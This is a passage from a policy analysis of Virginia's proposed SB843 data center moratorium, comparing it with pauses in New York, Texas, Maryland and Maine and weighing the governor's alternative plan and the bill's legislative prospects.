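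The bill also contains permanent rules. Utilities would have to put large data centers in their own rate class and charge that class the full cost of serving them. Regulators would have to make data centers cover any increase in energy prices they cause. Virginia's SB253 gives the SCC much more discretion, and SB843 reportedly adds no rules on rates.

Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, did not sign the bill that summer. Quartz (2026) reported that her office called it complicated and said it would take time to work through with legislators. On July 14, after talks with the legislature, she issued Executive Order No. 62, which pauses some of the same permits. The order applies only to discretionary permits for data centers that can use at least 50 MW.

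MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year* reports that the order covers expansions as well as new sites, but not projects whose state applications were already complete. The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, including quantum computing, and doesn't affect local permits.

According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026), the order sets no fixed deadline. The firm wrote that the pause runs until the Department of Public Service finishes an environmental impact statement, which Hochul said should take one year. Most accounts therefore describe the order as a one-year pause, and Quartz reported that it would last no longer than that, but it could last longer if the study is late. If the study finishes on time, New York would resume approvals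 in July 2027, the month SB843 would stop them in Virginia.

The order is a stopgap while Hochul decides whether to sign the bill. *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the bill was still waiting for her on September 2. Signing it would extend the freeze to projects between 20 and 50 MW and add the permanent rules on rates.

### Texas: two letters from the governor

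Texas is the country's second-largest data center market, after Virginia. In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, wanted the state to become an "epicenter of AI development." By the following summer he was running for reelection, and a June poll from the University of Texas found that 56 percent of respondents opposed building data centers in their communities.

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott wrote to the state's utility commission and to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid. He told them to approve no more data center connections until they had audited the projects waiting to connect. *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026) reports that more than 1,800 projects were waiting, totaling 474 GW, over five times the grid's record demand.

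The audit covers the 250 to 300 projects that ERCOT was about to study as its first batch, according to Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*. That is far fewer than the number of projects in line. ERCOT had already planned many of the checks and moved them forward, so some of the delay would have happened without Abbott.

Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that to pass the checks, a developer must prove it controls its site, show orders or delivery schedules for equipment that takes months or years to arrive, and have committed $50,000 per megawatt. A project that fails loses its place in the batch. Abbott also wanted information on tax breaks, water use, ownership and effects on neighbors.

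His letter set no minimum size, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig thought it was aimed at projects of 75 MW or more because it referred to ERCOT's existing review process (*Texas imposes new audit requirement for data center projects*, 2026). Data centers already operating were not affected. Regulators let ERCOT keep processing new projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

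On September 21 Abbott wrote to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which handles air and stormwater permits. Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, reported that the agency was to issue no permits to data centers until ERCOT and the state's water board had finished their audits. Abbott said the agency would need the audit results to judge future applications.

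This second pause lasted less than eight weeks. Abbott lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat. On November 13 his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and the agency resumed its normal reviews, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). ERCOT had not yet published its findings, which are due on December 10. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called on the agency's commissioners to resign.

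Hinojosa has promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws, so Texas could pause them again after she takes office in January. A governor's letter can start or end a pause like Texas's, but Virginia's legislature would have to pass a second law to end SB843 early.

### Maryland, Maine and Congress

Maryland's Montgomery and Prince George's counties lie across the Potomac River from Northern Virginia. In June 2026, Montgomery paused new data center permit applications for six months by executive order. The county council then took up a bill to extend the pause to 18 months and cap the size of data centers, with a vote scheduled for July 28, according to Venable. Prince George's adopted a two-year moratorium in early July, after a county task force reviewed the industry. Baltimore and Frederick counties, also in Maryland, have adopted pauses too.

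Prince George's County paused data centers after studying them. Virginia would do the same under SB843, since JLARC published its data center study in 2024. Pausing after a study makes sense if the county or state uses the time to turn the findings into rules.

In the spring of 2026, Maine came closer than any other state to enacting a moratorium. Its legislature approved an 18-month pause on large projects, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it in April (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*).

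Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a nationwide halt on building or upgrading data centers of 20 MW or more until federal safeguards for consumers, communities, workers and the environment are in place, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026). As of July 2026, Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House energy committee, supported the idea, but few other members of Congress from either party did.

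### What the pauses have done so far

The clearest result in Texas is more information about data centers. Before Abbott's order, state agencies had asked data center operators about their water and electricity use, and only 28 companies had replied. During the pause, ERCOT asked about community impacts and received responses for 93 percent of 465 projects. The two surveys went to different groups, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the second group had a strong reason to answer because no project could connect until the audit was done.

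SB843 would not create that incentive because its end date is fixed. If Virginia wanted to learn which of Dominion's contracts represent real projects, it could do as Texas does and make a place in the queue depend on the developer's answers.

Permitting also continued during the Texas environmental pause. FracTracker, which monitors the oil and gas industry, and Public Citizen found 35 permitting actions for data center projects in the weeks after Abbott's September letter. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) lists them: the agency assigned engineers to 14 permits or fast-tracked them, approved stormwater coverage for 11, certified emissions estimates for seven and published notices for three.

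Abbott's press secretary replied that the pause covered approving permits, not processing them, and that the agency had approved none. That explanation accounts for the notices and the engineers, but it is hard to reconcile with the 11 stormwater approvals. The agency later suspended some construction permits, shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper. If SB843 passed, Virginia's DEQ would have to check whether it issues any approvals without human review.

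**Lawsuits** have so far affected local governments most. Hill County, Texas, voted 3 to 2 to pause data centers, power plants and large battery projects outside its towns. A developer, RCM Hill, sued, arguing that the county had no legal authority to impose the pause. The company said it had spent more than 16 months and nearly $1 million on a planned 1,235 MW data center and had contracts to buy the land for more than $80 million. The county then dropped the moratorium and adopted new review requirements (Texas Public Radio, *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements*, 2026). Virginia's counties face the same argument under Dillon's Rule. A statewide moratorium passed by the legislature would avoid that argument, but not claims about vested rights and takings.

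There is less evidence on whether companies leave. A developer gave up its project in Oldham County, Kentucky, after the county's moratorium, but a developer can easily find another county. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the development stopped by Hochul's order at $10 billion, but halted projects can resume. None of the accounts of the New York and Texas pauses names a company that moved a project to another state, and both pauses are too recent to show whether companies will.

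They are also a poor guide to whether developers would rush to get approvals before SB843 began. Abbott's and Hochul's orders took effect immediately. New York developers had some warning because the legislature had passed its bill 40 days earlier, but Virginia developers would have more than eight months between the release of Perry's draft and the start of the ban.

### How SB843 differs

SB843's moratorium would last three times as long as the freeze in New York's bill and twice as long as the one Mills vetoed in Maine. Among the pauses that have taken effect, Prince George's two-year moratorium is the closest in length. Three years is less unusual among proposals, such as Oklahoma's bill, which would pause construction until November 2029.

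Pauses that cover both local and state approvals are rarer. Under Hochul's order, a developer can spend the year getting zoning and site approvals from a town, then apply for state environmental permits when the pause ends. Abbott's letters didn't affect local approvals either, and Maryland's counties can pause only the approvals they issue themselves. An earlier New York proposal, Senate Bill 9144, would have covered both state and local permits, according to Troutman Pepper Locke, but the bill that passed covers only state permits. SB843 would pause both kinds of approval, so projects would take longer to restart than in New York.

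SB843 would also stop far more construction than New York's order, because Virginia is the largest market. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* reports that Virginia had 11.275 GW of data centers in operation. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that data centers waiting for a grid connection in New York came to nearly 12 GW in May 2026. The pipeline New York paused is thus about the size of what Virginia already runs, while Dominion alone has 54.9 GW at some stage of contracting. Virginia would also set a bigger precedent, which Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Long and Webb was the industry's real worry about New York.

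Texas is the only market of similar size to have tried a pause, and Cobler already expected it to overtake Virginia. A three-year ban in Virginia would probably speed that up, unless Hinojosa also kept Texas closed to new data centers. A project that moved to Texas, unlike one that moved to Ohio, would no longer raise the capacity price Virginians pay, because ERCOT's market is separate from PJM's.

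## The governor's plan, the rival bills and the votes SB843 needs

The governors of New York and Texas paused data center approvals with an order or a letter. Virginia's governor has also signed an order on data centers, but it doesn't pause approvals, so a statewide pause would need a law. Perry filed SB843 in mid-October 2026. By early December, the bill had two sponsors and had not come to a vote. Legislators will not debate it until the 2027 session opens in January.

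### What Spanberger proposed

Governor Abigail Spanberger signed Executive Order 22 on September 18, 2026, 25 days before Perry released SB843, and announced bills for 2027. She calls the order and bills together the Data Center Accountability Framework. The plan followed a months-long budget fight over the industry's tax exemption, Beyer (2026) reported in *Spanberger issues executive order to hold data centers ‘accountable’*. Several environmental groups had demanded a moratorium in the previous weeks, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Spanberger takes aim at data center secrecy* (2026), but the plan did not include one.

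Much of the plan is about secrecy. A company looking for a site may ask officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement, a contract that can stop them from telling the public how much water and power a project would use. The order bars state agencies from signing new agreements that hide a project's public incentives, expected demand for resources or effects on the community. It does not bind counties, which often negotiate directly with developers, according to All Virginia News' *Spanberger’s EO 22 Rewrites Virginia’s Data-Center Rules Without Declaring a Moratorium* (2026). Spanberger wants the legislature to extend the ban to local governments.

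Some of the order took effect at once. It limits the help that the state's economic development agency can give new data centers of 25 MW or more, such as preparing sites and speeding up permits. State agencies must also finish noise rules for data centers faster and study the combined effect of backup generators where data centers are clustered. A planning guide for local governments is due within 120 days, which would be January 16, 2027.

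None of this prevents a developer from getting a site plan or an air permit. Losing state help could hurt a project in a rural county that needs money to prepare land for building, but it would probably matter little to a company with a site in Loudoun.

The bills would go further. Spanberger and Democratic legislative leaders previewed them in Richmond on November 10 but had not yet filed any, according to *Spanberger, Va. Democrats pitch medical debt relief, data center limits for 2027* (Schmidt and Heckt, 2026). Besides banning local nondisclosure agreements, the governor's proposals would make data centers pay more of the cost of transmission and protect areas short of water from evaporative cooling, which removes heat by evaporating water.

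The part closest to SB843 would end by-right approval for data centers that use more than 25 MW. Under that rule, Hanover County's elected board would have had to vote on a hyperscale project that zoning allowed by right. Loudoun and Prince William have already made most of this change, so the rule would matter more in counties that haven't.

Schmidt and Heckt write that this requirement would apply "regardless of prior project approvals." That could mean only that approval of one building on a campus would not cover the next. It could also mean that developers with old by-right status would need a board vote, including the developers of the 23 older Loudoun projects that the county's pause does not cover. The second reading would raise the same vested rights questions as SB843.

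| | SB843 | HB1515 | Governor's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Perry, with Roem | Delegate Irene Shin | Bills not filed as of the November preview |
| Local approvals | Banned | Final approval banned | Local approval required above 25 MW |
| State permits | Banned | Not covered | Tighter environmental rules |
| Minimum size | None reported | None | 25 MW for the local approval rule |
| End date | July 1, 2030 | July 1, 2028, or sooner if utilities connect every waiting data center | None reported |

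Under the governor's plan, a county could keep approving data centers as long as its board voted in public. That fits what Spanberger said in August, when she called moratoria "a local choice" and FOX 5 DC reported that she opposed a statewide ban. Her November agenda, which came out four weeks after SB843, did not include a moratorium. She said more proposals would follow, so she could still propose one, but nothing in her record so far suggests she wants Perry's bill.

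Spanberger and Perry, both Democrats, describe the problem in similar terms. In a September statement quoted by Giella (2026) in *America's biggest data center state faces new regulation*, Spanberger said that before she took office, Virginia "did not have a clear or coordinated plan" for the industry's effects. Perry has complained about growth "without guardrails." But they disagree about whether the state should keep approving data centers while it writes the rules.

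The governor's office said environmental leaders had called the framework the strongest data center action in the state's history, according to Newsroom America. The office had an interest in publicizing the most favorable reactions, but environmental groups did have reason to be pleased. Spanberger's plan takes up three of the four aims that the Piedmont Environmental Council was lobbying for in 2025. The fourth was state review of large projects, and accounts of the plan do not mention a state agency with the power to refuse a project because the grid can't supply it.

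The Southwest Virginia Data Center Transparency Alliance welcomed the governor's order but said it would not stop projects already under way, such as a proposed Google campus in Botetourt County, All Virginia News reported. The group asked for a special session and a moratorium. A special session could in theory have acted months before SB843's start date. Under Perry's timetable, Google would have until July 2027 to get its approvals.

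### HB1515 and the other moratorium bills

Perry's bill is one of several. In October, Williamsburg Yorktown Daily reported that legislators would debate a slate of bills to halt data center development. HB1515 is the easiest of them to compare with SB843. Irene Shin, a Democratic delegate from Fairfax County, introduced it on January 23, 2026.

HB1515 would bar localities from giving final approval to new data centers until July 1, 2028, or until utilities have fulfilled "all pending requests" from data centers to connect to the distribution system, whichever comes first.

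The idea behind the first condition is sensible. If Dominion cannot supply the data centers that counties have already approved, approving more only adds to the queue for power. A Fauquier County resident writing for a group called Protect Remington made this case in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for* HB1515, pointing out that some approved data centers would have no power for many years.

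Utilities would almost never meet the condition, because some data centers in Dominion's queue have connection dates as late as 2031 and new requests keep arriving. The bill does not limit "pending" to requests made before it took effect. If new requests counted, a company that already owned data centers could help keep competitors out by asking for more power. The bill also doesn't distinguish between utilities' territories, so one unfilled request in Loudoun might block an approval in a county that Appalachian Power serves.

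A developer could argue that requests from some of the largest data centers don't count, because the bill refers to distribution service and those centers connect directly to the transmission grid. Even under that reading, utilities would have to clear every smaller request before the ban could end early. HB1515 is therefore best read as a ban until July 1, 2028.

If the legislature had passed the bill in 2026, it would normally have taken effect that July and lasted up to two years. The same text passed in 2027 would last one year, a third as long as SB843. The bill also does not affect state permits, so a developer could get an air permit from DEQ during that year and be ready to build soon after the county acted.

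#### What the House did with it

The House Rules Committee assigned the bill to its Studies Subcommittee. The subcommittee recommended on February 2 that the House put it off until 2027, and the full committee agreed on February 6, according to FastDemocracy's *Local approval of data centers; temporary moratorium*. Both were voice votes, so there is no count of members for and against.

MultiState counted 61 data center bills in the 2026 session, of which 46 carried over to 2027 and 15 went to the governor. Because delay was so common, the decision on HB1515 is weak evidence of how delegates would vote on a moratorium if they had to. Four days after the committee's vote, Virginia Mercury's *Virginia legislators cast a wide net on energy* (2026) drew a stronger conclusion, saying the first half of the session showed that legislators had "no intention of stopping the data center boom, even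 temporarily."

HB1515's status is unclear. BillTrack50's *Local approval of data centers; temporary moratorium* lists the bill both as continued to the next session and as having died on March 14, 2026. That was the last day of the regular session, so the tracker may apply that date to every bill that had not passed.

The deadline for carried-over bills is a more serious problem. House committees have usually had to act on them by November or early December, before the second session begins, and a bill that misses the deadline dies. Neither tracker lists any action on HB1515 after February 6. If the bill has died, Shin could file the same text again in January, so the setback would mostly be lost momentum.

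Several moratorium bills could help Perry by showing that other legislators also want a moratorium, but her version might not survive. Legislative committees often combine similar bills. In 2026 the Senate merged a bill from Senator Adam Ebbin into Roem's SB94, according to Virginia AWWA. A committee could do the same with SB843 and produce a shorter ban, or one that covers only large data centers.

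### Public support for a pause

*Rally in Richmond to stop Virginia data centers* (Nwoko, 2026) reports that hundreds of people rallied in Richmond for a moratorium on October 24, citing energy costs and the environment. Environmental groups held their smaller event in Hanover County 18 days later. The rally is good evidence that the campaign can organize people well before a session. It doesn't show how other residents of legislators' districts feel, and neither do the comments on HB1515, since people who oppose data centers have more reason to write in.

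Polls would be more useful, but the available ones don't measure support for a pause. In a Christopher Newport University poll from early 2026, 63 percent of Virginians wanted a law requiring new data centers to use renewable or nuclear energy, Cardinal News reported. An even larger majority favored noise studies. Both questions assume that companies will keep building. Someone who wants cleaner power for new data centers might support a pause until they have it, or might think such a law would make a pause unnecessary.

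There seems to be no published poll of Virginians on a three-year statewide ban, and the results of one would depend heavily on its wording. "Should Virginia pause new data centers until it has a plan for the grid?" would probably get more support than a question that mentioned lost construction jobs, but SB843 reportedly doesn't require a plan. The 2026 poll came before the summer's disputes over the Golden–Mars line and Loudoun's pause, so opinion may have changed since.

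Joe Luppino-Esposito, a Loudoun resident who works for the Pacific Legal Foundation, told Giella that some complaints about noise, pollution and household bills were valid. But he asked whether new regulations would improve residents' lives or slow the industry "for slowing them down's sake." He was talking about regulation in general rather than SB843, but it is a fair question to put to Perry, because many of the power lines her constituents object to would go ahead under her bill.

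### The calendar

Virginia's constitution opens the regular session on the second Wednesday of January. In odd-numbered years the session normally lasts 46 days, two weeks less than in even-numbered ones. If the legislature keeps to its usual pattern, SB843 would face roughly these dates:

| Step | Date in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Session opens | January 13 |
| "Crossover," when each chamber must finish its own bills | About February 9 |
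| Session ends | About February 27 |
| Governor must act on bills passed late in the session | About March 29 |
| Legislators return to consider vetoes and amendments | About April 7 |
| SB843 takes effect | July 1 |
| Election for all 140 seats in the legislature | November 2 |

Perry would have about four weeks to get the bill through at least one Senate committee and the Senate floor. The House would then have less than three weeks.

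One difference from 2026 could help her. That year the House put HB1515 off for a year without rejecting it, because bills can carry over from an even-numbered year to the next odd-numbered one. Bills can't carry over from 2027 to 2028, so a committee could still let SB843 die without a vote, but it couldn't tell supporters that the bill had only been postponed.

### The Senate

A senator's bill starts in a Senate committee. SB94 is a useful guide to the votes SB843 might get because it also limited which data centers localities could approve. According to Virginia AWWA, the Local Government Committee passed SB94 8 to 5 with one abstention, and the Finance and Appropriations Committee passed it 10 to 5. The full Senate passed it 21 to 18 with one abstention.

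SB94 would only have restricted data centers to industrial land. It would have failed if two senators had switched from yes to no. SB843 is much more restrictive, so Perry would have to keep nearly all of SB94's yes votes or find new ones.

She might find some. Her bill on transmission costs, SB339, passed the Senate by a large majority in 2026, and the bill for state review of large projects won votes from both parties. But a senator can support fairer power bills or a closer look at the grid and still oppose a moratorium. Republicans may also object to the state taking over local decisions. According to Schmidt and Heckt, they raised that concern in 2026 about a bill to allow more housing in commercial areas.

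Democrats won 21 of the Senate's 40 seats in 2023, when all were last on the ballot. If every senator votes, a bill needs 21 votes, or 20 plus a tie-breaking vote from the lieutenant governor, Democrat Ghazala Hashmi. With a majority that small, one absence could decide a close vote. Louise Lucas, the Senate's president pro tempore, faces federal corruption charges and missed the November announcement of the Democratic agenda.

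### The House

The votes look easier to find in the House, where Democrats won 64 of 100 seats in November 2025. SB843 could pass there without Republican votes even if 13 Democrats voted against it.

SB843 would start in the Senate, but it would also need to pass the House, which has been less willing to restrict data centers. In 2026 the House stopped SB339 and both versions of state review, all of which were milder than a moratorium. It also wanted to keep the sales tax exemption that the Senate tried to end. Legislators met on April 23 to settle that dispute but went home within hours without a deal. The law firm Whiteford's *Virginia Data Center Tax Reform* (2026) described "significant rifts among the Democratic majorities."

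Much could depend on which House committee gets SB843. The Labor and Commerce Committee postponed SB339, and the Rules Committee postponed HB1515. SB94 went to the Committee on Counties, Cities and Towns, and a much weaker version of it became law. The Speaker, Don Scott, decides which House committee gets a bill, so he could help or hurt SB843 without taking a public position on it.

Scott and the Senate majority leader, Scott Surovell, joined Spanberger to present the November agenda. "Virginia Democrats are united and ready to get to work," Scott said, according to Newsroom America's *Spanberger and Democratic Leaders Preview 2027 "Moving Virginia Forward" Agenda* (2026). Neither leader's reported remarks addressed a moratorium, but both committed to a package that lets Democrats vote for data center legislation without supporting one. A delegate who is nervous about SB843 could support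 the governor's bills and tell voters that the legislature had acted.

The election makes that choice harder, because every legislator seeking reelection will face voters on November 2, 2027, four months after the ban would begin, and some will face a primary challenge in June. In Loudoun, a vote for the pause could be popular, and most of the lost construction work would come after the election. But in a county that hopes for its first data center, or where many voters work in the building trades, a legislator could lose the seat over the same vote.

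Democrats could also disagree about how the issue fits their main campaign theme, the cost of living. Perry can link data centers to rising electric bills, but SB843 would almost certainly not lower those bills before the election. The governor's proposals to shift transmission costs to the industry address the same complaint more directly.

### The governor's choice

If both chambers passed SB843, Spanberger could sign it, veto it, or send it back with amendments. It would also become law if she did nothing by the deadline.

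A veto would probably be final, because overriding one takes two-thirds of the members present in each chamber, or 67 delegates and 27 senators if everyone attends. Even if all 64 House Democrats voted to override, they would need three Republicans to join them. In the Senate, a party with 21 seats would need six votes from outside the party.

Amendments would give Governor Spanberger more control over the result. In 2026, legislators passed bills that gave some people serving sentences for marijuana offenses an automatic hearing to reconsider those sentences. Spanberger's amendments required each person to file a petition instead, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services. She could similarly amend SB843 so that the moratorium applies only in counties that request it.

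That change would match Spanberger's view that a moratorium is a local choice, and it would give Loudoun's pause the clear legal basis it now lacks, but the moratorium would no longer be statewide. A majority in each chamber would have to accept the change. If either chamber refused, the original bill would go back to Spanberger, who could veto it after the legislature had adjourned.

Spanberger will not be on the ballot in 2027. Her term ends in January 2030, and Virginia does not let governors serve two terms in a row, so if she signed Perry's bill as written, another governor would be in office when the ban expired that July.
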